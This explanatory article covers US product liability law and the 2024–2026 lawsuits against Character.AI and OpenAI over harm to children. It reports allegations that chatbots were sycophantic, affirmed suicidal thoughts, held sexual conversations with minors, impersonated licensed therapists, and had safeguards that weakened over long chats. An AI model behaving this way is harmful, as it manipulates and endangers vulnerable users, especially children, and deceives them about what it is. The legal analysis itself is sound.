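# Developer liability when children use general-purpose AI

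## How product liability works

Under product liability law, a company that makes or sells a defective product must pay for injuries the defect causes. In the United States, this law developed around machines, vehicles, medicines and household goods. Since 2024, parents have used it to sue AI chatbot companies, alleging that a chatbot harmed their child. Many of these chatbots are general-purpose AI, built for many uses and kinds of user rather than for children in particular. Judges in these cases have to adapt rules that earlier judges developed for products such as lathes, gas pipes and cigarette lighters.

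Product liability is a branch of tort law. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) defines a tort as an act or omission that causes a legally recognised harm to a person or to property. The usual remedy is compensatory damages, which is money for the loss, including pain and suffering. In exceptional cases a court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct. Damages are also meant to deter harmful conduct. Most tort law is state law, so the United States has no single rule on defective products. Judges made most of this law case by case, and legislatures have since added statutes.

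### Negligence and strict liability

A plaintiff, the person who sues, can usually bring a product case in two ways. The older way is negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty, normally to take reasonable care; that the defendant breached it by acting carelessly; that the plaintiff was injured; and that the breach caused the injury. To prove causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that the link between them is close enough to fairly hold the defendant responsible. This second requirement, called proximate cause, typically limits liability to injuries that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated. Much of the argument about children is over which injuries meet that test.

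Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove carelessness. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff generally needs to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was defective at the time, and that the defect caused an injury. California's supreme court gave the rule its classic statement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* A piece of wood flew out of William Greenman's home workshop lathe and struck him on the forehead, and his experts blamed inadequate set screws. Traynor (1963) wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable when it markets an article, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The purpose was to put the cost of such injuries on manufacturers instead of on people "powerless to protect themselves". Greenman's wife had given him the tool for Christmas,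 but Traynor thought the details of the sale should not decide the outcome. The same reasoning applies to a child hurt by something a parent bought.

A jury can find a product defective even if it finds that the maker was not negligent. *Tincher v. Omega Flex, Inc.* (Castille, 2014) describes a trial that ended this way. In 2007 lightning struck near the Pennsylvania home of Terrence and Judith Tincher, and a fire followed, fed by gas from a punctured steel tube that supplied their fireplace. The Tinchers' experts criticized the maker's conduct, saying that Omega Flex had never tested its flexible tubing against lightning, although tests were available. The company's experts answered that the tubing met every industry standard and that those standards did not anticipate lightning. The evidence about the tubing itself was that its wall was a hundredth of an inch thick, about the thickness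 of four sheets of paper. The jury found that Omega Flex had not been negligent but that the tubing was defective, and it awarded the Tinchers nearly $959,000.

Those answers are compatible, because a careful company can still sell a dangerous product. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (Tobriner, 1978), the California court said to look at the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. Strict liability still doesn't require manufacturers to insure against every injury. The judge in the Tinchers' case told the jury that a maker need not choose the safest design, and that a product is not defective merely because someone can get hurt using it.

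### The three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sorted product defects into three kinds in section 2 of its 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability. The Tinchers' gas tubing can illustrate all three.

Suppose first that one length of tubing had left the factory with a crack, while every other length was sound. That would be a manufacturing defect, because the unit departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care. Tobriner's example is the one machine in a million with a broken part, where the word "defect" needs little explanation.

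The Tinchers instead claimed a design defect, arguing that every length of tubing was too thin because the company had designed it that way. Their experts compared the tubing with black iron pipe, which is ten times thicker and far harder for an electric arc to puncture. The defence experts replied that flexible tubing resists corrosion, bends when a building shifts and needs fewer joints where gas might leak. They said thicker walls would leave little practical difference between the tubing and iron pipe. Design claims nearly always lead to a similar argument about how much a safer version would have cost and which benefits its users would have lost.

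A product has a warning defect when its maker gives inadequate instructions or warnings. The tubing might have been acceptable if its instructions had told installers how to guard against lightning. According to the Tinchers' evidence, the installation guide did not direct installers to follow the fire codes on lightning. Both sides agreed that it did not require a bonding clamp, which evens out electrical charge between metal parts of a house. It is unclear whether better instructions would have helped, because the experts disagreed about the clamp. The company's experts thought that a properly attached clamp would probably have prevented the fire, while the Tinchers' experts said that a clamp at one point would not have been enough.

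A plaintiff has to prove different things for a manufacturing defect than for a design defect. The Texas Supreme Court considered a case in which the parties disputed whether a Ford pickup's rear axle came loose and caused a crash, or came loose because of the crash. It threw out the jury's verdict because nobody had asked the jury whether the part deviated from Ford's specifications. In the opinion, reprinted in CALI's law-school casebook chapter *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, the court explained that without that question, the jury might have based its verdict on the truck's design. A design claim in Texas requires proof of a safer alternative.

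Under section 2, only manufacturing defects carry liability "even though all possible care" went into the product. The tests for design and warning defects depend on foreseeable risks and on reasonable alternatives or instructions, which is close to the language of negligence. Copies of a program are normally identical, so claims about chatbots fall mostly under design and warning. In a state that follows section 2, the family of an injured child would therefore usually have to prove something close to negligence, even though the claim is called "strict" liability.

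### The Restatements and why states differ

A Restatement is a systematic summary of judge-made law, with numbered sections that make it look like a statute, though it is not one. The American Law Institute (2025) says Restatements are addressed mainly to courts and reflect the law as it stands or as it "might appropriately be stated by a court", and the second phrase leaves room for reform. Restatement rules have no force of their own, as the teaching site Open Casebook explains, but judges generally find them persuasive and sometimes adopt them as the law of their state.

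Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts makes a business strictly liable for selling "any product in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user". The rule applies even if the seller took every possible care and the injured person bought nothing from the seller. The American Law Institute adopted the section in 1964, when there was hardly any such law. Arnold notes in *Rethinking Design Defect Law* that its drafter, the torts scholar William Prosser, worked from a handful of recent cases. Nearly every state nevertheless adopted the section.

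The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* was meant to replace section 402A, but its rule on design defects met resistance. Under section 2(b), a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. The plaintiff therefore has to show a better design. Many courts had required plaintiffs to show only that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or that its risks outweighed its benefits.

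Florida's supreme court declined to adopt the Third Restatement in a case about asbestos. William Aubin had developed an incurable cancer after breathing dust from building compounds that contained Union Carbide's asbestos. An intermediate court applied the Third Restatement and set aside his judgment, in part because he had not shown that the company's processing made the asbestos more likely to cause that cancer than the raw mineral. The supreme court reinstated the judgment in *Aubin v. Union Carbide Corporation* (Pariente, 2015). Pariente wrote that a Restatement "is not a uniform code" and that the Third Restatement brings negligence back into strict liability. She cited courts in Connecticut, Kansas, Missouri, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin that had also declined to adopt it. The Wisconsin court had objected that section 2(b) requires a plaintiff to prove more than an ordinary negligence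 claim does.

Not every court accepted the older text in full. California removed the phrase "unreasonably dangerous". Tobriner worried that juries would read it as protecting any product the public already knew to be dangerous, so that a company could use its product's bad safety reputation as a defence. A family's chances against a chatbot company can therefore depend on which state's law applies.

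### What a ruling establishes at each stage

Most news about AI liability concerns cases at an early stage, and readers easily mistake a procedural ruling for a finding of fault. A case begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff alleges what happened and requests relief. The allegations are unproven, and the plaintiff's lawyers choose which parts of a child's conversations with a chatbot to include. The case may be in a state court or, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, in a federal court if the parties live in different states and the dispute involves more than $75,000. A federal judge may therefore have to decide a question of Florida or California tort law.

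The defendant can respond with a motion to dismiss, often arguing that the law gives no remedy for what the complaint describes. In deciding the motion, the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI companion app, and against Google, in a suit by the mother of a teenage boy who had died by suicide. The judge accepted that Google might plausibly have known of a defect, based on an allegation that its employees had raised concerns in 2021. The law professor Goldman noted in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not yet consider evidence from Google about what it had done afterwards to correct the problem. The judge held that such a claim can exist but did not decide whether the app was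 defective or caused the death.

The ruling also has little authority over other cases. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) notes that a federal trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, or even the same judge in a different case. An appeal court's decision would carry more weight, but a federal defendant that loses a motion to dismiss has no automatic right to appeal immediately, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a page on the Florida suit by the free-speech group FIRE. In June 2025, Johnson's *From Dolls to Downloads* reported that most rulings on apps and social media had only let plaintiffs pursue their claims.

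Losing the motion is still expensive. The case then moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over documents and witnesses answer questions under oath. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, warn companies that even if they eventually win, they may face broad discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, along with pressure to settle. Discovery is often the first time outsiders could see evidence of what a developer knew, though material exchanged in discovery does not automatically become public.

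After discovery, either side may ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours that side. If the judge grants a defendant's request, the claim fails unless the plaintiff wins on appeal. If the judge refuses it, the plaintiff must still persuade a jury.

At trial the plaintiff must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. The verdict settles the facts only for the parties to that case, so another jury may reach a different conclusion about the same product. Two Florida juries did so in cases about the asbestos that injured Aubin. One held Union Carbide responsible for all of a carpenter's damages. Aubin's jury assigned the company 46.25 per cent of the fault and divided the rest among companies that had used its asbestos in their own products, which reduced the award against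 Union Carbide from $14.2 million to about $6.6 million.

Appeals can reopen a verdict years later. The Tinchers sued in January 2008 and won in October 2010. In November 2014, Pennsylvania's supreme court overruled the precedent that had governed the state's design claims and sent the case back to the trial court to reconsider Omega Flex's objections. The jury's split verdict still illustrates two separate claims, but it is weak evidence that the tubing would fail the court's new test.

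The overwhelming majority of civil cases end before trial, many of them in confidential settlements. A settlement compensates the family but leaves the legal question unresolved. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it doesn't want its internal documents read out in court, and outsiders usually can't tell which.

### Children, and products made for everyone

This scheme suits children poorly. They are worse than adults at recognizing danger, so a warning that would protect a parent may mean nothing to a child using the product. They do not choose or buy most of what they use, so they cannot pick a safer version. Adults are also expected to supervise them, so a manufacturer can blame those adults for an injury. All three problems were present in *Calles v. Scripto-Tokai Corporation*, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2007. A three-year-old started a fatal fire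 with a utility lighter that her mother, knowing the risk, kept on the top shelf of a kitchen cabinet. The company argued that it had no duty to make a product meant for adults child-resistant.

That lighter was a product for adults that a child had got hold of. A general-purpose chatbot serves adults and children with a single design, and the developer may not know which of them is typing. A novelist working on a scene about self-harm and a fourteen-year-old in distress can send nearly the same message. If the chatbot refuses both, the novelist loses something useful; if it answers both in the same way, the child may get an answer fit only for the novelist. A child-resistant catch on a lighter takes an adult a moment to open, whereas a limit on conversation can take away part of what the adult came for. The developer could treat the two differently if it knew their ages, but age assurance,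 meaning any method of establishing or estimating whether a user is a minor, has its own errors and burdens. A stated birth date is easy to falsify, and an identity check makes every adult hand over documents to ask a question.

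## The lawsuits over children and chatbots

Families began to test these rules in October 2024, when a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son. By December 2026, dozens of private plaintiffs and at least eleven states had sued either that company or OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Most of what the public knows about the children's conversations still comes from the families' complaints, though the companies have admitted a few facts.

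### Garcia and the other suits against Character.AI

Character.AI is a companion app where users hold open-ended conversations with "characters", which may imitate a fictional hero, a celebrity or a therapist. Many of the characters are written by other users. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. The app was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024, so the company was offering it to children of his age throughout the time he used it.

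In her complaint, Garcia objected to both what the characters wrote and how the company had designed the app. She alleged that characters held sexual conversations with her son, and that one repeatedly brought up suicide after he had mentioned it. She also said that some characters claimed to be real people, including a licensed psychotherapist. She alleged that the company had designed the app without age checks, a way to block indecent content or a way to report problems.

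Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google, where both founders had worked. Her claims included strict liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. In May 2025, federal judge Anne Conway dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but let most of the others continue. She treated the app as a product for the claims about its design, and declined for the time being to hold that its output was protected speech. She made no finding at that stage about what the app did to Sewell.

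No jury made such a finding. In January 2026 the defendants announced that they had agreed to settle Garcia's case along with other families' suits in Texas, Colorado and New York. They did not publish the terms. Because of the settlement, no appeals court reviewed Conway's order.

The other suits covered a wider range of injuries. Two Texas families had sued in December 2024. The mother of a 17-year-old autistic boy alleged that a character, when told that his parents limited his screen time, wrote sympathetically about children who kill their parents. The parents of an 11-year-old girl alleged that the app had exposed her to sexual content since she was nine. In September 2025 three more families sued, two from Colorado and one from New York. One of the Colorado suits concerned Juliana Peralta, who died by suicide in 2023 at the age of 13. By November 2025 the two law firms leading this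 litigation had six cases against Character.AI pending in federal courts, according to their petition, which is on file with the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), an order about the later ChatGPT suits.

A family whose child survived has to prove a different kind of harm, such as psychological injury or sexual exploitation. But the design allegations were much the same in all these suits, and the defendants settled the fatal and non-fatal cases together.

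### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a San Francisco state court on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide that April, at 16. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork the previous autumn. According to the complaint, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the conversations grew friendlier, he began to talk about his life, and the chatbot eventually became his "confidant and therapist".

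The Raines blame the design of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. A petition in the Superior Court of California lists the features that they and seven other plaintiffs complain of. ChatGPT had a persistent memory, which kept personal details from earlier conversations, and human-like mannerisms that suggested empathy. It was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with users and affirm their feelings. It also encouraged users to keep talking and was available at any hour. The plaintiffs say these features work together. They say that when a teenager confides something painful, ChatGPT stores it and later refers back to it in a warm and approving tone, which gives the teenager less and less reason to turn to anyone else.

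A second group of allegations concerns what OpenAI knew and could have done. The Raines say the company was already tracking the themes of Adam's conversations and that its systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm. According to Bloomberg Government, they also say OpenAI could have stopped such conversations or sent them for human review, because it already used similar technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If true, this would help them show that a safer design was feasible. In October 2025 they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately loosened ChatGPT's rules on discussing suicide before releasing GPT-4o. That is an accusation of intentional misconduct, which is more serious than carelessness and could support punitive damages.

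The Raines pleaded design defect and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence, and an unfair business practice under California law. They also brought a wrongful-death claim, which compensates parents for their own losses, and a survival action, which continues the claim Adam could have brought had he lived.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says that he misused it. But on the day the Raines sued, it acknowledged in a blog post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken over a long conversation. This admission supports the family's account of how the product behaves in general, but it doesn't establish what happened in Adam's conversations or whether a stronger safeguard would have saved him.

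### A companion app and an assistant as defendants

Character Technologies and OpenAI are in different positions, although the complaints against them are similar. Character Technologies makes a companion app, and emotional attachment is much of what such an app offers. A plaintiff who complains that the characters seem human and that users return to them daily is describing what attracts customers. The company can hardly call a teenager's attachment to a character an unexpected use, particularly when the app's age rating allowed 12-year-olds to use it.

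Children usually start using a general-purpose assistant for something other than companionship. Adam Raine began with schoolwork, as did most of the other teenagers in these suits whose first use of ChatGPT is known. Their families therefore have to explain how a homework tool became a confidant, and they point to its memory, warmth and sycophancy. In effect, they argue that OpenAI added a companion app's features to a product that parents had no reason to distrust. That argument depends more on internal documents and other evidence of particular design decisions than Garcia's did, because Character.AI openly offers companionship.

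The assistant also has more benefits for a court to weigh. In August 2025 OpenAI claimed more than 700 million weekly users, according to the petition in the Superior Court of California, and most of them want help with ordinary tasks. Those benefits help OpenAI defend only the features these users need. Memory helps someone with a long project, but it is harder to see who benefits from a model that agrees with everything.

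OpenAI trained the model and also runs the app, so it is less able than some companies to blame a supplier. Character Technologies also ran its own app, but Garcia argued that Google had contributed to the underlying technology and should share the liability.

### The coordinated California cases

On November 6, 2025, two law firms that had represented Garcia, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Fortune (2025) reported that the firms acted for six adults and one teenager, 17-year-old Amaurie Lacey, and that four of the seven had died by suicide. All seven plaintiffs said that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative.

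The assisted suicide and involuntary manslaughter claims mentioned in news reports on these suits are civil claims, not criminal charges. They use a doctrine called negligence per se. If a plaintiff shows that the defendant broke a statute meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court can treat the violation as carelessness without separate proof of what a reasonable company would have done. According to the petition, Lacey's father and three other plaintiffs rely on California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one of them also relies on the manslaughter statute. The Raines did not plead negligence per se.

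The petition is advocacy. It attributes all five deaths among its eight cases, including Adam Raine's, to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", using the same words each time. Nothing in the petition shows that a doctor diagnosed either teenager with such a disorder, and the phrase looks like stock wording written by lawyers.

California allows a single judge to manage complex suits from several counties if they share questions of fact or law. The plaintiffs in the seven new cases asked for this and wanted the Raines' case included. OpenAI supported them. The Raines objected, as did First County Bank, which was suing as executor for a woman killed by her son. On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the Superior Court of California granted the request and brought twelve cases together as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, number JCCP 5431. He also froze all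 twelve until a permanent judge took over. During the freeze, no one could pursue a challenge to the pleadings, California's counterpart to a motion to dismiss. The freeze also delayed the Raines' case, which they had filed ten weeks before the others.

In August 2026, Ethan Schulman, the permanent judge, appointed four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. There were about two dozen cases in July, when plaintiffs' lawyers told Schulman to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). By December 1 there were 33 (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

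Most of the publicly described cases are about adults. Two of the eight cases in the original petition, Raine and Lacey, involved minors, and Habib, filed in October 2026, brings the number in the coordinated group to at least three. The adults' claims vary. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes plaintiffs who say that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and plaintiffs who say that it endorsed suicidal thoughts. A ruling in an adult's case in the coordinated group could therefore decide whether the children's claims can go forward, even if it doesn't address age.

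The cases remain separate under coordination. The petition relies on a 1992 California decision about some 600 breast-implant suits, in which an appeals court said that coordinated cases need not go to trial together. Each family must still prove what caused its own child's death, but the families can share the expensive part of the work, which their lawyers expect to include questioning at least 20 company employees and 15 expert witnesses.

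Shared management also means that one ruling by Schulman could settle a legal question for all 33 cases. Focal News reports that OpenAI has argued in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it outside strict product liability. If Schulman agreed, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still argue negligence. An appeal would go to California's First Appellate District.

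### Habib and the other suits of October 2026

Charbel Habib, a civil engineer in Lebanon, sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, over the death of his son Mathias. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* describes Mathias as a religious 15-year-old who liked art and photography and kept the peace among his friends. According to Focal News, he began using ChatGPT in 2023, which means he was 13 at most. He used it at first for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith.

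The family alleges that the conversations changed after Mathias mentioned a book about the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher Marcus Aurelius. They say ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophical mentor and steered him toward the idea that a good person is bound to suffer. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. Mathias wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in late March 2026 and died in April. The family says that ChatGPT neither ended that conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it romanticized the deaths of ancient philosophers.

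This case differs from Raine in two ways. First, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, says that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause for his death. OpenAI can contest this account, but if it holds up, the company will find it harder to argue that the boy's distress had another cause. Second, much of a conversation about Stoicism looks harmless. A filter that looks for explicit mentions of self-harm would have found none until late March, so the family needs to show that a reasonable safeguard would have recognized the danger earlier or acted on it once Mathias spoke plainly.

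The original eight plaintiffs all complained about GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew from ChatGPT for ordinary users in February 2026. Mathias's last conversations were therefore probably with a later model. Evidence about the rushed release of GPT-4o may have little bearing on that model's design, and the Habibs may need other internal documents from OpenAI. They may also be able to argue that OpenAI had received several complaints about other teenagers' deaths by the time of those conversations.

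Tech Justice Law and its partners filed three other suits that day. Two, for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that ChatGPT drove the plaintiffs into psychosis. A day earlier, a mother and her two children had filed a proposed class action in federal court over OpenAI's collection of children's data (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The family's claim doesn't depend on anything the chatbot wrote to a child.

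### The state suits

States have sued both companies, mostly under consumer-protection law. Kentucky was the first, suing Character Technologies in January 2026. Its attorney general alleged that the company had presented a dangerous app as safe for children. The company announced its settlements with families that same month, but a private settlement does not prevent a state from enforcing its own laws. Pennsylvania's narrower suit against Character Technologies, also filed in 2026, relies on the state's medical licensing rules because officials allege that characters posed as licensed medical professionals.

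Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*, the state wants a court to declare ChatGPT and Altman a public nuisance, and OpenAI is fighting to keep the case away from a state jury. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares, such as health or safety. The theory lets a state treat many injuries as one public problem and ask the court to order the defendant to abate it. States have used it against makers of opioids and tobacco, with mixed results.

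Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each state filed in its own courts, but they share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe without a good basis for saying so. They cite suicides, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions as examples. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent and of doing too little to find out which users are children. Some of the complaints go well beyond children. Iowa's, for example, has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

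State consumer-protection statutes usually ban deceptive and unfair business practices. To prove deception, an attorney general generally has to show that the company made a claim likely to mislead ordinary consumers about something important to them. The state doesn't normally have to show that the claim led to a particular child's death, so it largely avoids the question of causation, which is the hardest one for the Raines and the other families who sue. The behaviour of the child or the parents also matters much less. The deaths described in a state's complaint are evidence that the company's safety claims were false.

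An age rating can therefore support different claims in the two kinds of case. In Garcia's suit, the 12-and-over rating helped show that the company expected young users. The eight states allege that OpenAI's own "12+" and "13+" age classifications were among the measures that made ChatGPT look safer than it was. In their case the rating is itself the alleged wrong, because a parent might have relied on it.

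State suits also offer different remedies. A state can ask for an injunction, a court order to change a practice, and for civil penalties that may apply to each violation. Penalties normally go to the state, so an injured family may receive nothing. A company might comply with an order against deception by changing its advertising but not its chatbot. A state that wants a different design has to rely on the ban on unfair practices or on a theory like nuisance, and would then face many of the same arguments about feasibility and cost as in a product case. The Raines' claim under California's unfair competition law has a similar limit, since private plaintiffs can use that law to obtain an injunction or get money back, but not to collect damages for a death.

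The states also have a recent precedent for negotiating. In August 2026, Meta settled with state attorneys general over teenagers' use of social media. Bernard and Hendrix call the settlement a landmark and note that many of the claims against OpenAI resemble those against Meta. Including Florida's case, nine state courts may now consider similar accusations against OpenAI, and they could reach different conclusions.

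The table lists the principal cases as of early December 2026. For suits by states, it gives the latest known step.

| Case | Defendants | Child's age | Main legal theory | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia (Florida) | Character Technologies, founders, Google | 14 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| Two Texas families | Character Technologies, founders, Google | 17 and 11 | Product liability, negligence | Settlement announced January 2026 |
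| Three Colorado and New York families | Character Technologies, founders, Google | 13 (Peralta); two other minors | Product liability, negligence | Settlement announced January 2026 |
| Raine | OpenAI, Altman | 16 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Part of JCCP 5431 |
| Lacey | OpenAI, Altman | 17 | As in Raine, plus negligence per se | Part of JCCP 5431 |
| Habib | OpenAI | 15 | Product liability, negligence, wrongful death | Filed October 2026; part of JCCP 5431 |
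| Children's data class action | OpenAI | Minors | Unlawful data collection | Filed in federal court October 2026 |
| Kentucky | Character Technologies | State is plaintiff | Consumer protection | Filed January 2026 |
| Pennsylvania | Character Technologies | State is plaintiff | Medical licensing | Filed 2026 |
| Florida | OpenAI, Altman | State is plaintiff | Public nuisance, among others | Filed June 2026; OpenAI opposes a state jury trial |
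| Eight further states | OpenAI | States are plaintiffs | Consumer protection, children's data | Filed October 14, 2026 |

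## When a child counts as a foreseeable user

The companies in these suits did not build their chatbots specifically for children. A company in that position can argue that it has no duty to make its product safe for a child, and American courts disagree about whether that argument works. Some ask whether the child was an intended user, someone the maker designed and sold the product for, while others ask whether the child was a foreseeable user, someone the maker should expect to use it even if it wasn't meant for them. The leading cases involve cigarette lighters, because a three-year-old is plainly not an intended user of a lighter but may well be a foreseeable one.

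### The lighter cases

Early on October 10, 1985, three-year-old Kenneth Hempstead took a disposable BIC lighter from his stepfather's trouser pocket and set fire to the bedding of his 11-month-old brother, Zachary Griggs, who was seriously injured. The parents sued BIC in a federal court in Pennsylvania, arguing that the company should have made the lighter hard for a small child to light. They didn't claim that it had malfunctioned. For the purposes of its summary judgment motion, BIC accepted that the danger was foreseeable and that a child-resistant lighter was feasible. That left the judge to decide whether the company had any duty to make one.

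Caldwell (1992), in *Griggs v. Bic Corp*, held that it did not. He reasoned that a ruling for the family would also turn the makers of matches, knives, stoves and scissors into insurers against every injury to an unsupervised child. He considered it the parents' job to keep obviously dangerous things away from children, and Kenneth's mother had admitted knowing both the danger and her son's habit of playing with matches and lighters. Caldwell listed about ten decisions that had reached the same result. He also dismissed the negligence claim because he thought a maker's duty was the same under both theories.

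The appeals court agreed with him only on strict liability. Pennsylvania required a product to be safe for its intended use, and in *Griggs v. Bic Corporation*, Rosenn (1992) thought that an intended use implies an intended user. Small children were not intended users of lighters, so the strict liability claim failed even if the fires were predictable. Negligence concerns the maker's conduct, and a careful maker considers anyone it can expect to endanger. Rosenn called this a trade-off, because strict liability spares the plaintiff from proving fault but protects fewer people than negligence, which also covers unintended users whom the maker should have foreseen.

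For negligence, the risk also had to be unreasonable. Rosenn used federal estimates that, from 1980 to 1985, children playing with lighters started home fires that killed an average of 120 people a year and injured at least 750. The fires cost $300 million to $375 million a year, or 60 to 75 cents for each lighter sold, when the average lighter cost less than a dollar. Rosenn thought BIC's only opposing interest was financial. He sent the negligence claim back to the trial court, where the family would still have to prove that a child-resistant design would have stopped Kenneth.

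A similar fire in New Hampshire led to a different answer on strict liability. In November 1991, three-year-old Douglas Moore used a BIC lighter to start a fire that severely burned his 17-month-old brother. The federal judge sent the state's supreme court a certified question, a request for an authoritative answer on state law. He asked whether the injured child could bring a design claim if BIC had meant the lighter only for adults and the danger to children was obvious to everyone concerned.

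*Kathleen Price v. BIC Corporation* (Horton, 1997) held that the maker of a product meant for adults can be liable when children foreseeably misuse it. New Hampshire juries apply a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers to the public as a whole outweigh its benefits, given what safer designs would cost. An obvious danger can therefore still be unreasonable if the maker could have removed it cheaply, as BIC apparently could. A judge may end the case, however, if the product's usefulness completely outweighs the risk or if the risk is negligible.

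The choice of test mattered a great deal. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire cited several decisions holding that makers of adult products had no duty to make them child resistant. Those decisions applied the consumer-expectations test, a test of whether a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The ordinary buyer of a lighter is an adult who already knows that it is dangerous in a child's hands.

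Texas took a position between these two. Rita Emeterio bought disposable lighters for her bar, and her daughter, Gloria Hernandez, took some for her own use. In April 1995 Hernandez's five-year-old, Daphne, got one from a purse on the top shelf of a closet and started a fire that severely burned her two-year-old brother, Ruben. The manufacturer, Tokai, made lighters both with and without child-resistant features, and Emeterio had chosen the ones without, knowing that child-resistant lighters were available.

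In *Hernandez Ex Rel. Emeterio v. Tokai Corp*, a case about a lighter, Hecht (1999) wrote that a maker's intention to sell only to adults does not protect it from liability. But he told courts to measure the lighter's usefulness by its value to those adults. He assumed that a child who plays with a lighter may get hurt, so the risk he told courts to weigh was how likely adults were to let a child get hold of one and how bad the result would be. The family also had to prove that a safer alternative existed, as Texas law requires, but Hecht held that this proof alone was not sufficient.

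Pennsylvania's own supreme court reached the question in *Phillips v. Cricket Lighters* (2003). On the night of November 30, 1993, two-year-old Jerome Campbell pulled his mother's purse down from the top of the refrigerator, found a Cricket lighter and set fire to some linens. Jerome, his mother and another of her children died. Chief Justice Cappy agreed with Rosenn on both claims. Strict liability required a product to be safe only for its intended users. Cappy saw "some visceral appeal" in holding a company liable for harm it could have foreseen and avoided, but he said negligence law already provided for this.

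Cappy weighed five factors to decide whether the lighter companies had a duty of care: the relationship between the parties, the social utility of the companies' conduct, the nature and foreseeability of the risk, the consequences of imposing a duty, and the public interest. The relationship was clear only for the mother, who had bought the lighter, but the other four factors also favoured a duty to her children. On utility, Cappy asked whether leaving out a child-resistant feature makes a lighter more useful, and he saw no evidence that it does. The negligence claim could therefore go to a jury. Families suing over chatbots would want a court to frame the utility question in the same way, because the company would then have to defend the lack of a particular safeguard and could not rely on the value of chatbots in general.

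### Pennsylvania after *Tincher*

*Phillips* relied on a firm separation between strict liability and negligence, which three of the participating justices rejected. In a concurring opinion, Justice Saylor accepted the result under existing law but argued that judges cannot really assess a design without assessing the designer's conduct. Castille, one of the two justices who joined him, wrote the decision in the Tinchers' gas tubing case eleven years later. That decision overruled the 1978 precedent behind the intended-user rule.

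A plaintiff in Pennsylvania can now prove a design defect in either of two ways. The first is to show that the danger was "unknowable and unacceptable" to the ordinary consumer. Castille listed the intended user among several considerations that affect what that consumer expects. The second is to show that a reasonable person would think the probability and seriousness of the harm outweighed the cost of precautions. Castille did not mention intended users when he stated this test.

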